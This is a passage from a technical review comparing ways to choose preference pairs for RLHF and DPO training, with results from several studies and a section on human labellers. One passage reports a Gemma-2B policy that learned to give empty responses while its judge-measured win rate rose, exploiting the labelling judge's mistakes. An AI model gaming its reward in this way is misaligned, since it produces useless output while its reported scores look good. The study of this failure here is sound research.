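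Systematic errors do more damage because the same error appears in many pairs. Dong and colleagues measured the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt. It averaged 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B. If the relation is linear, a correlation of 0.19 makes the higher-scoring of two random responses about 0.21 standard deviations longer than the other, and the highest-scoring of eight about 0.54 standard deviations longer than the lowest. Selecting the extremes therefore more than doubles the length difference that the policy learns from.

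The policy trained with UltraRM-13B wrote the longest responses and scored 20.7 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 31.3 for the one trained with the less biased reward model. When Dong and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward before ranking the candidates, responses became about 42% shorter and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose to 38.1. On Arena-Hard, which did not adjust for length, the score fell from 29.1 to 22.1.

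These errors went into training because the preference labels also came from the reward model. An independent labeller could reject the overrated responses, so it is worth labelling some pairs with wide predicted gaps, even though most of those labels will only confirm the prediction. The labeller won't correct errors it shares with the reward model, such as a preference for long answers.

Extreme pairs can be poor training examples even when the scores are accurate. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained four models on pairs made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. As they increased the number of candidates from 5 to 200, performance fluctuated or declined. They then took seven points in each prompt's distribution of rewards: the minimum, the maximum, the mean $\mu$, and the points one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ on either side of the mean.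 They built 21 datasets, one for each possible pair of these points.

The best results usually came from pairing a preferred response near $\mu+2\sigma$ with a rejected one near $\mu-2\sigma$. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, this pair gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than the usual pairing of the best response with the worst. Pairs with narrow gaps did much worse, and $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$ gave 34.6%. Still, no pair left a model worse than it was before DPO.

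Xiao and colleagues point to overfitting to explain why pairing the best response with the very worst is a bad choice, because these pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. The worst of 200 responses may fail in some obvious way that the policy can learn to avoid without learning much about what makes an ordinary response better. Label noise can't explain the result, because it shrinks as the gap widens. If one standard deviation equals one unit of reward, the better response wins 98% of the time at a gap of four and 99.6% at the gap expected from 200 candidates.

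To fix this, they pair the best of all the candidates with the worst of only five. They use the worst of five to approximate $\mu-2\sigma$, but under a normal distribution it lies only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean on average. The exact position may therefore matter less than avoiding the far tail. With this rule, more candidates did improve the policy, up to a point.

Training on a single pair also discards what the developer knows about the other responses. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated eight responses to each mathematics or programming problem and compared DPO on the best and worst with GraphDPO, a loss that uses the whole ranking. GraphDPO compares each response with all those in lower-ranked groups and ignores differences within a group, such as between two correct answers. Without reference solutions, GraphDPO scored 92.4% on school mathematics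 and 72.9% on programming, while DPO scored 87.1% and 68.4%. An earlier ranking method that forces tied responses into a strict order gained much less. However, all eight responses must be judged. A program can check answers at little cost, but a full ranking by human labellers would cost far more than one comparison.

### The dispute over close pairs

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings, then trained a Llama 3 8B model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Training on the widest gaps produced the best policy, and training on the narrowest produced the worst. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same pattern in image generation, where four images give six possible pairs. DPO on only the pair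 with the widest gap learned faster and reached better final performance than DPO on all six, while DPO on the narrowest pair did worst.

Pang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to *likelihood displacement*, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses. The loss can't prevent this because it depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities. If the better response becomes $e$ times less likely and the worse one $e^2$ times less likely, the loss at $\beta=0.1$ still falls from 0.69 to 0.64. Pang and colleagues suggest that this happens more often when the two responses are nearly the same, because the gradients become unstable.

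MixDPO first trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, starting with the widest gaps. It then trains the policy to imitate the preferred response in each of the remaining 7,387 pairs, whose ratings are closer. The paper reports better results than with DPO and several of its variants on three benchmarks. This is a good reason to keep close pairs that already have labels, but a weak reason to pay for more. If two responses are almost equally good, imitating either would teach the policy nearly the same thing, so the label adds little.

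In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) instead favour pairs with the smallest gap. They use a DPO-trained model to calculate each response's implicit reward, subtract the loser's reward from the winner's, and keep the 10% of labelled pairs with the lowest result. Across four datasets, training on these pairs beat five other ways of selecting the same amount of data, and beat training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of cases.

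Qi and colleagues base their argument on the size of the gradient. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in implicit reward. The weight is 0.5 when the difference is zero and about 0.05 when it is 3, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly contribute little to the gradient. But they usually measure the difference with one model and train another. At the start of DPO, the new model's implicit rewards are all zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The argument therefore holds only to the extent that the same pairs are difficult for both models.

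Their rule keeps pairs on which the model disagrees with the label, as well as close calls. When the model favours the loser, the difference is negative, so the pair comes before every tie in the ranking. Some of these pairs are mislabelled, and on others the model is wrong. Without a label, the winner is unknown, so the rule can reduce a labelled dataset but can't choose the next query.

The two sides partly measure different things. Pang and colleagues use the gap in quality according to an outside judge, while Qi and colleagues use the gap that a trained model has learned. If a policy gives a correct proof and a flawed one the same implicit reward, the pair has a wide gap by the first measure and none by the second. Such a pair has a clear label, and the policy can still learn from it. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues instead for pairs where the reward gap is wide and the policy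 already gives the better response a higher probability. Its theorem gives a smaller upper bound on DPO's error when training uses such pairs more often, but this doesn't prove that training is faster, and the result assumes that the original sampler is uniform.

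## Does choosing pairs beat choosing at random?

The rules for choosing a pair can pick different pairs from the same candidates. Suppose a policy generates four responses to a prompt and the three members of an ensemble score them as follows.

| Candidate | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
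| C | 3.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.56 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.16 |

A simple wide-gap rule sends A and D to the labeller because their mean rewards differ the most, by 3.0. The rule that maximises variance picks A and C, because the members' estimates of A's chance of beating C are 13%, 89% and 52%. Double Thompson sampling picks the same pair, since two members rank A first and one ranks C first. DeltaUCB, with a margin of one standard deviation, picks C and D, because C's optimistic estimate is 3.46, compared with 2.16 for A, and D has the lowest pessimistic estimate.

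Random choice ignores the scores and is equally likely to pick any of the six possible pairs. It needs no ensemble and almost no computation, so a selection rule has to beat it by enough to justify the scoring.

### The entropy-and-margin rule

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, designed a rule for DPO that needs neither an ensemble nor a separate reward model. The program first ranks a large batch of prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, which it estimates by averaging $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over eight samples, and keeps the prompts with the highest values. It then generates two responses to each of these prompts and labels the pairs with the widest implicit margin, which is the gap in DPO's implicit reward $\hat r$:

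$$\big|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big|$$

The entropy stage favours prompts for which the policy spreads its probability over many possible responses, while the margin stage favours pairs in which it ranks one response far above the other. Muldrew and colleagues reasoned that some of these rankings would be wrong, and DPO makes its largest updates on those pairs. At a margin of 3, DPO gives a pair a weight of 0.95 if the label contradicts the policy's ranking and 0.05 if the label agrees with it.

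Whether the rule helps depends on how often the policy is wrong. If the policy gives one response a 95% chance of winning and is right 95% of the time, the average weight is about 0.09, far below the 0.5 that a pair with no margin gets. The rule helps when the policy is overconfident. If the policy is right on only 60% of these pairs, its forecasts are off by 35 percentage points, and the labels can correct this large systematic error. Muldrew and colleagues found many confidently wrong rankings among the pairs their rule selected, so their policies were often overconfident.

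They tested the rule on two tasks, with GPT-4 as both labeller and judge. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters completed film reviews in a positive tone, and a Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarised Reddit posts. After each batch of 128 labels, they reset the policy to its starting weights and retrained it on all the labels so far. The table gives average win rates over nine random seeds, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written text for summaries.

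| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Most of the gain came from choosing pairs by margin, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone. As labels accumulated, its lead over random choice shrank from six points to two on film reviews but grew from one point to four on summaries.

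Liu and colleagues, who developed SEA, later ran a fully online version of the rule on the summarisation task. SEA, which uses an ensemble, needed fewer labels to reach the same win rates.

### The same rule on newer models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh and colleagues applied both stages of the rule to four newer policies: Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from UltraFeedback. They trained each policy for 625 steps of online DPO with 64 pairs per step, and gave random choice the same labelling budget as the selection rule.

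The judges varied widely in quality. DeBERTa is a small, weak reward model, Skywork is much stronger, and Beaver specialises in safety. Three sizes of GPT-5 were the high-quality judges. In each setting, the judge that labelled the training pairs also compared the finished policy with its starting version. Oh and colleagues ran every combination with three random seeds. The following table counts how often each rule had the higher average win rate.

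| Judge | Combinations of task and policy | Random choice higher | Selection higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Many of the differences are smaller than the spread between seeds, and Oh and colleagues conclude that selection brings no consistent gain. The results are worse for selection with the GPT-5 judges. When the full GPT-5 judged UltraFeedback responses, random choice produced a win rate of 54.7% and selection 49.0%, with standard deviations below one point, so the policy trained on selected pairs was no better than its starting version. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85% with random pairs and 66% with selected ones.

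Selecting pairs seemed to help prevent collapse. Oh and colleagues measured each policy's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after training. On the harmlessness task, training Gemma-2B on random pairs cut its accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver as the judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With selected pairs, accuracy hardly changed. The standard deviations for random pairs were about 16 and 14 points, so some runs were much worse than the average. The Beaver result would fit one run in three losing nearly 30 points and the other two losing almost nothing.

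Such a collapse can be invisible in the win rate. When Oh and colleagues tracked Gemma-2B during training with Beaver, the average length of its responses to 16 test prompts fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate rose above 70%.

Selection didn't always prevent large drops in accuracy. On UltraFeedback with Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B both lost more than nine points on average, whether pairs were selected or random. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed only under selection. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six cases with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. A single bad run can produce such an average, so this is weak evidence that selection stabilises training.

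The selection rule also took about 20 times as long as random choice. One cycle of generating candidates, choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds on one GPU, compared with nine seconds for random choice. The extra time produced no reliable improvement here, though three minutes of GPU time might cost little compared with human labels.

All of these results concern one rule, which Oh and colleagues describe as based on uncertainty, although its second stage picks the pairs whose ranking the policy is most certain about. Their experiment therefore doesn't test the variance rule, double Thompson sampling or any other rule that uses an ensemble. They also report the policies' scores only after the last step, so a rule that reached the same quality as random choice with half the labels would look no better than random choice.

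Three differences between the experiments could explain why the gain disappeared. Muldrew and colleagues used a few hundred labels, while Oh and colleagues used thousands. Muldrew and colleagues also trained each policy for 50 to 70 passes over its small set of pairs, which could easily make it overconfident. Oh and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that modern models learn so much before RLHF that almost any pair of their own responses is enough to steer them. One way to test these explanations is to train the newer models with Muldrew and colleagues' number of labels and training schedule, then change one of the two at a time.

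### Whether the label trains a reward model or the policy

Selection has a better record when the labels train a reward model. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling greatly reduced the number of labels needed, and Zhao and Jun found that their selection rule produced more accurate rewards than random choice. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for models that check each step of a chain of reasoning. A model trained on 256,000 examples from the set kept by the paper's selection method was consistently better at finding mistakes in reasoning than one trained on the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million.

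The results are less favourable when the policy trains directly on the labelled pair. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, labels on the pairs infomax chose produced good reward models but poor policies. The opening example suggests why. A label on A and C is very informative for the reward model, because its members rank them differently. But DPO would use that label to make one of the two most promising responses less likely.

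The entropy-and-margin rule complicates this explanation because it helped policies directly in one study but not in another. The rule picks pairs with wide margins, so only the first result fits the idea that policies learn best from clear contrasts.

A direct test would use the labeled pairs from each selection rule in two ways. One policy would train on them directly with DPO. The same labels would also train a reward model, which would label new pairs for a second policy. If uncertain pairs produce the worse policy when used directly and the better one when used through a reward model, then whether choosing them helps depends on how the labels are used.

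### Whether one policy or many models wrote the candidates

*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports the largest gains over random pairs, using candidates written by 30 models of very different ability. Oh et al. drew all their candidates from the current policy and suggest that random pairs work well in such a pool because its responses are already well suited to training.

The spread of quality matters because a reward model can't reliably rank candidates whose differences are small compared with its errors. Suppose its typical error is 0.5. The correlation between estimated and true rewards is 0.97 when the candidates' true rewards have a standard deviation of 2, but falls to 0.71 when one policy wrote all the candidates and the standard deviation is only 0.5. In the second case, a wide-gap rule often picks a pair that is much closer in quality than it looks.

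Choosing pairs can beat random choice without a mixed pool, since Muldrew and colleagues managed it with one policy. Researchers could measure how much a mixed pool contributes by varying the share of candidates that come from the policy itself, while keeping the rule, labeller and training loss of *ActiveUltraFeedback* fixed. If the advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB shrinks steadily as that share rises, developers who sample only from their own policy should expect much less from these rules than the published results suggest.

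### What selection is compared with

Asghari et al. report a tenfold saving over offline RLHF, so their figure includes the benefit of fresh responses. Muldrew et al. and Oh et al. test random choice in the same training loop, so their comparisons isolate the effect of the selection rule.

Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version with random queries. The uncertainty version used a larger network to turn embeddings into rewards, but they state that a larger network didn't improve their other algorithms, so this difference probably doesn't confound the comparison much. However, they developed each algorithm separately by trial and error, so one may be better tuned. Repeating the experiment would be difficult because the prompts come from an internal collection, and they say they don't aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

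Even a random baseline in the same loop is unreliable if researchers run it only once. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) treats repeated random baselines as the minimum standard. It cites a finding that the reported performance of random sampling differed by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. It also warns that random sampling can match or beat active learning when a model has few labels to start from, when labels arrive in large batches, or when the data change over time. All three conditions can occur in RLHF.

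The number of runs limits what the existing experiments can show. In the more stable settings of Oh and colleagues, win rates typically have a standard deviation of two or three points between seeds. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an experiment needs about 25 runs of each rule for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. Three runs are enough to show that selection did badly with GPT-5 as the judge, but they can't rule out gains as small as those Muldrew and colleagues found on film reviews with 768 labels. Researchers could answer the question with fewer runs by starting both rules from the same seeds and prompts and publishing the whole learning curve for each pair of runs.

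### Whether the uncertainty estimate is any good

Rules that choose pairs by uncertainty rely on the estimate being highest where a label would be most informative. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested this for five ways of estimating uncertainty, comparing active with random queries for each. It measured how well the reward model predicted preferences throughout the run.

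| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Active compared with random queries |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | Clearly better |
| Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights | Clearly better |
| LLMCMC, which samples plausible weights | Clearly better |
| PreferenceEKF, the paper's own method | About the same |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network | No improvement |

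A researcher who tried only one method could have concluded that active selection works, if the method was ensembles, or that it doesn't, if it was dropout.

Uncertainty estimates can also fail on unfamiliar data. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) tested models that predict formation energies, a task unrelated to preferences, on data unlike what they were trained on. Over five seeds, choosing examples at random did at least as well as choosing the most uncertain ones. One kind of estimate did no better than random choice even after recalibration. Online RLHF faces a similar problem, because the policy keeps producing responses unlike those the reward model has seen.

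Policy entropy is a particularly doubtful measure of how much could be learned from labels. Muldrew and colleagues, like Oh and colleagues, compute it from the probability of the whole response, so it grows with length. A 200-token answer whose log-probability falls by 0.5 per token scores 100, while a ten-token answer whose log-probability falls by 1 per token scores only 10, even though the policy gave each token in the short answer a lower probability. The entropy stage therefore tends to favour prompts with long answers, and it doesn't measure whether the policy ranks two answers as people would.

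The formula may also partly explain the poor policies that infomax produced in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. That version of infomax calculates upper and lower bounds on each response's reward separately, then combines them. In the opening example, every member puts A exactly 1.0 above B, so they all agree on how often A would win. But the separate bounds allow A's reward to be high while B's is low, or the reverse, so A's calculated chance of winning ranges from 66% to 79%. The variance rule of Asghari and colleagues compares the two responses within each member, so it correctly gives zero uncertainty.

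A developer could easily check an uncertainty estimate before relying on it. They could sort a few thousand pairs into groups by estimated uncertainty, buy the same number of labels for each group, and train a separate copy of the reward model on each set. If labels from the most uncertain group don't improve predictions on new pairs more than labels from the other groups, no selection rule based on that estimate will help much.

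### Which outcome the study measures

The best query depends on what the label is meant to improve. In the opening example, the variance for A and C is 0.097, only slightly higher than the 0.084 for B and C. Labelling B and C is therefore almost as useful for a reward model that has to rank every response, but B hardly matters for the policy because no member ranks it first. Li and Yan make the same distinction in their theory and direct queries towards the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy.

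Liu and colleagues raise a related objection to the experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, who judged double Thompson sampling by the quality of the final choice. The method comes from a setting in which every response shown to a user counts. A rule designed to improve the final choice might have done better.

Different measures can give opposite results within one run. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, Oh and colleagues found that selection gave all three policies higher benchmark accuracy but lower win rates. A study that reported only one of these measures would have found a clear winner.

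Studies should therefore report reward-model accuracy, the policy's win rate and its general abilities from the same runs. The win rate should come from a different judge than the one that labelled the training pairs, since a policy can learn to exploit the labelling judge's mistakes, as Gemma-2B did with its empty responses.

### Separating the pairs to label from the pairs to train on

If uncertain pairs are best for the reward model and wide-gap pairs are best for the policy, a developer could use both. People would label the uncertain pairs to train the reward model, and the policy would train on pairs that the reward model scores far apart.

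In the opening example, the labeller would compare A with C. Suppose the developer then reweights each ensemble member by how well it predicted the label. If C wins, C's average reward rises from 1.9 to 2.9, above A's 1.95, so the policy trains on C against D. If A wins, C's average falls to about 0.96, and the policy trains on A against D. If the labeller had compared A with D instead, A would almost certainly have won, and C's reward would have remained uncertain.

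Three studies have tested parts of this proposal. The closest to it is by Asghari and colleagues, who query the pair with the highest variance and train the policy on the highest-scoring candidate against the lowest.

In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used far fewer labels. They had a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write four responses to each of 16,800 prompts, then had GPT score between 400 and 4,800 of these responses. They trained an evaluation model on the scores, used it to rate the remaining responses, and trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst response to each prompt. With 1,700 scores, this raised performance by more than one point on both AlpacaEval 2 and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Building training pairs directly from the same scores raised it by less than 0.1 points.

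Choosing which responses to score mattered less. Chen and colleagues compared random choice with two rules that pick responses or prompts as different from each other as possible. On MMLU with five worked examples, the better rule beat random choice by 0.3 to 0.8 points at every budget. On AlpacaEval 2, random choice beat both rules at two of the four budgets and lost to at least one at the other two. None of these differences was much larger than the spread between runs. More labels didn't reliably help either. With random choice, the AlpacaEval 2 gain was 1.4 points at 1,200 labels and 0.9 at 4,800, even though the evaluation model's accuracy kept improving.

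*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) collected labels throughout training and used them to update both a reward model and the policy. Between rounds of labelling, the reward model labelled many more pairs of the policy's new responses. In one task, the policy had to fit as many of 30 common words as possible into a short text. With 4,000 new labels and 64,000 pairs labelled by the reward model, D2PO reached a higher reward than online DPO did with the same number of labels from the true judge. A simple task like this favours the method, because a reward model can learn to spot 30 words much more easily than what makes an essay good.

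D2PO also tests selection directly. One version sent the labeller the pairs with the smallest estimated reward gap, while another sent random pairs. The two generally performed about equally well, and random pairs worked better on one task. A small gap can mean that the two responses are similar in quality or that the reward estimates are too uncertain to tell which is better, so this result doesn't count against rules that measure disagreement between ensemble members.

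| Study | Pairs or responses to label | Extra pairs the policy trains on | Benefit of the extra pairs | Benefit of choosing what to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Highest variance, or random | Highest against lowest estimated reward | Not tested separately | Higher win rate, but no separate figure |
| Chen and colleagues | Most varied, or random | Best against worst according to the evaluation model | More than 1 point, against less than 0.1 | Up to 0.8 points on one test, unclear on others |
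| Singhal and colleagues | Smallest reward gap, or random | Random pairs labelled by the reward model | Higher reward or faster learning on several tasks | Usually none |

The evidence for training on extra pairs is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing the queries, and it has some independent support. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) reran D2PO with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the result was competitive with online DPO that took its labels from a ready-made reward model. The rerun didn't compare ways of choosing the queries.

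Two other methods divide the labelling between people and models. ADPO, from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), uses a human label only when the policy's implicit rewards don't predict a clear winner, and otherwise trains on the predicted winner. It has only one estimate of the rewards, so it can't distinguish responses that are nearly equal in quality from responses whose quality is uncertain. AERO makes the same decision with an ensemble, and it beat choosing prompts at random.

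The proposal can miss errors that all ensemble members share. In the opening example, every member predicts with high confidence that A beats D, so the variance rule never sends that pair to a labeller, even though the policy trains on it. If A scores well only because it is long, the policy learns to write long responses, and no query targets the mistake. A developer could guard against this by using perhaps a tenth of the labels on randomly chosen pairs from the policy's training data. Those labels would also show how often the reward model ranks such pairs correctly.

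A full test needs four versions of the same training run, combining two ways of choosing queries (at random or by variance) with two sets of training pairs for the policy (the labelled pairs or wide-gap pairs scored by the reward model). *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that random choice worked better than infomax when the policy trained on the labelled pairs. In the study by Asghari and colleagues, where the policy also trained on wide-gap pairs, variance did better than random choice. But the two studies used different candidates, training losses and uncertainty formulas, so the reversal could have other causes. If the proposal is right, the same reversal should appear when only the policy's training pairs change.

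## What changes when the labellers are people

Most of the experiments on choosing queries used a reward model or a language model as the labeller. These experiments make some or all of the following assumptions, which fail with people:

- Labels arrive within seconds, so each query can depend on the previous answers.
- All labels express the same preferences.
- Long responses and near-identical ones are no harder to judge than others.
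- The share of wrong labels stays the same whichever rule picks the pairs.

Simulated labellers can also favour different responses from the ones people prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one that used stored facts about the person and one that did not. On the 291 pairs where the person found one response much better, a language model judge picked the same response 59.6% of the time, and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%. Both favoured the personalised response far more often than people did.

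Personal questions are an unusually hard test for a simulated labeller, and the one used by Dwaracherla and colleagues predicted about 75% of human labels on more general prompts. But testing a selection rule on a simulated labeller rewards it for quickly learning that labeller's preferences, including any that people don't share.

### Waiting for labels

Asghari and colleagues updated their reward model after every 64 labels, or about 310 times over 20,000 labels. A developer who buys those labels in six weekly batches gets six updates. The selection rule must then pick over 3,000 pairs at a time using the same uncertainty estimates, and the labels for many of those pairs may provide nearly the same information.

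Rules based on $\sqrt{z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z}$ can avoid filling a batch with similar pairs, because $\Sigma$ depends on the pairs' features, not their labels. The developer can update $\Sigma$ as soon as each pair joins the batch. If the uncertainty about concision starts at 1, it falls to 0.5 after three queued pairs that differ by one unit in concision alone, and the rule then selects pairs that differ in other features before any label arrives. An ensemble's disagreement changes only when its members train on new labels, so the developer would need another way to limit similar pairs.

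According to Lambert, developers usually throw out a larger share of the first batches of labels than of later ones because of quality problems. An uncertainty rule would base its first choices on these early labels. Lambert adds that vendors schedule work in high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so a developer can't pause until the policy is ready.

### Hard pairs produce wrong labels

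In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, two random responses have an average reward gap $g$ of 1.13, and at that gap the labeller picks the worse one 24% of the time. If we instead choose the pair with the closest rewards from the 120 pairs among sixteen candidates, the gap is only about 0.015, and the labeller picks the worse response 49.6% of the time.

The developer could ask several people and take the majority answer. The number of labels this requires is roughly

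$$m\approx\left(\frac{q}{\sinh(g/2)}\right)^2$$

where $q$ is 0.69 for a majority that is right 76% of the time and 1.28 for one that is right 90% of the time. For small gaps, $\sinh(g/2)$ is almost equal to $g/2$, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels.

| Reward gap | Wrong labels | Labels for a majority that is right 76% of the time | Labels for a majority that is right 90% of the time |
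|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 24% | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 38% | about 8 | about 26 |
| 0.2 | 45% | about 48 | about 160 |
| 0.1 | 48% | about 190 | about 660 |

For the closest of the 120 pairs, it would take nearly 9,000 labels to get as much information as one label gives on an average random pair. Collecting that many would be wasteful, because a reward model learns from many pairs at once, and 48 labels on 48 different pairs will usually teach it more than 48 labels on one. Still, the calculation shows how little a label on a close pair reveals about which response is better. Rules that query the smallest predicted gap have this problem, while rules that measure epistemic uncertainty avoid it only if their estimates are good.

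Limited evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 74% of the pairs where they had first found one much better, and in 59% of those where they had found it slightly better. With so few repeats, that difference could be chance. Overall agreement was 68%, even though the researchers had picked pairs with large differences. If a person's two answers are independent, 68% agreement means that about one label in five goes against that person's usual choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using such inconsistency to test whether a recorded preference is valid.

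Robotics researchers dealt with the same problem earlier. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) scores each query by the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when giving it. This score is the same quantity as the epistemic part $I$ of an ensemble's uncertainty. It favours questions whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give easily.

The formula works only if the learner knows what people find hard, and Bradley–Terry accounts only for the reward gap. Lambert shows two ChatGPT responses he was asked to compare that have almost the same content. Long texts are also a problem. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset, the conversation so far averages about 2,600 characters and each response about 1,700, or roughly 1,000 words of reading per query.

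One simple correction is to assume that the labeller guesses with some probability $\ell$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{\ell}{2}+(1-\ell)\,\sigma(g)$$

The earlier ensemble was split between a 90% and a 10% chance of winning. If the labeller guesses 40% of the time on a pair this long, the predictions for the label become 74% and 26%, and $I$ falls from 0.37 to 0.12. If the pair also takes three times as long to read, the labeller provides about a ninth as much information per minute. A developer could estimate $\ell$ for different lengths and subjects by asking some people the same question twice.

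### Disagreement that more labels won't remove

People may also disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreements to prompts with more than one valid reading, to tastes in length and format, and to refusals. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates mistakes and unclear instructions, which it calls noise, from differences in belief and experience, which it calls signal. Collecting more labels averages out mistakes, but when people differ in values, it only gives a more precise count of each side.

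Training exaggerates the majority view. Suppose 60% of people prefer a secular reply to a grieving user and 40% prefer a religious one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this split gives a reward gap of 0.41. If the reference policy writes both replies equally often and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy favours the secular reply by 58 to 1, so fewer than 2% of users would get the religious reply that 40% prefer.

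A developer can't tell from the labels alone when this is happening, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Suppose anonymous labels split evenly between A and B. Everyone may be choosing at random, half the people may always prefer A and the other half B, or everyone may have no preference but have to choose. All three cases produce the same labels, so no analysis of the labels can distinguish them.

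Asking the same person twice helps. If $D_{\text{between}}$ is the chance that two people disagree and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the chance that one person's two answers differ, the lasting disagreement between people is

$$\tau=2\,(D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}})$$

When labellers split evenly on a pair of responses, $\tau$ is 0 if everyone chooses at random and 1 if everyone has a fixed view. If two people disagree half the time and a person asked twice changes their answer 32% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.36. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference.

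Measuring this for each pair would be far too expensive. In their main test, Saravanan and colleagues used synthetic data with 512 anonymous labels per query, plus up to 64 repeated pairs of labels and 64 labels with the option to abstain. A developer would instead have to pool similar pairs, perhaps to find out which topics divide people.

Common quality checks hide the disagreement instead. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used up to five labellers per sample, kept the three who agreed most, and removed labellers considered unreliable. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues also kept the three most similar labels, dropped pairs where these still differed widely, and report agreement of 0.89. But keeping the most similar labels creates agreement by itself, because even if five people choose between two options at random, at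 least three will always agree.

This filter also works against rules that select pairs by uncertainty. A developer who sends labellers the most contested pairs may pay three to five people to label each pair and then discard it.

### Values missing from the candidates

Labellers can't express a preference for something that none of the candidates offers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people in five countries choose between responses written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but nearly all the English responses of 21 language models leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy.

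For the same prompts, four ordinary samples from a model included at least one response with traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one that emphasised economic and physical security 30% of the time. Asking the model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Standard training methods learned each of the values better from these responses than from ordinary samples, even when the ordinary samples came from 21 models.

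This supports the idea of asking one model for distinct approaches, which Gurung and colleagues tested only on programming and stories. However, the measurements cover only two broad dimensions of values and rely on a GPT-4o judge to classify the models' responses. The judge was 80% to 91% accurate on responses that people had written or edited to reflect known values.

### Response times

A label shows which response a person chose but not how strongly they preferred it. The time they took to choose may indicate the strength. In the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches $b$ for one option or $-b$ for the other. The total drifts at an average rate $v$, the difference in value between the options. The probability of choosing the better option is $\sigma(2bv)$, as in Bradley–Terry, and the average decision time is $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$.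 With $b=1$, the model gives the following figures.

| Difference in value | Better option chosen | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

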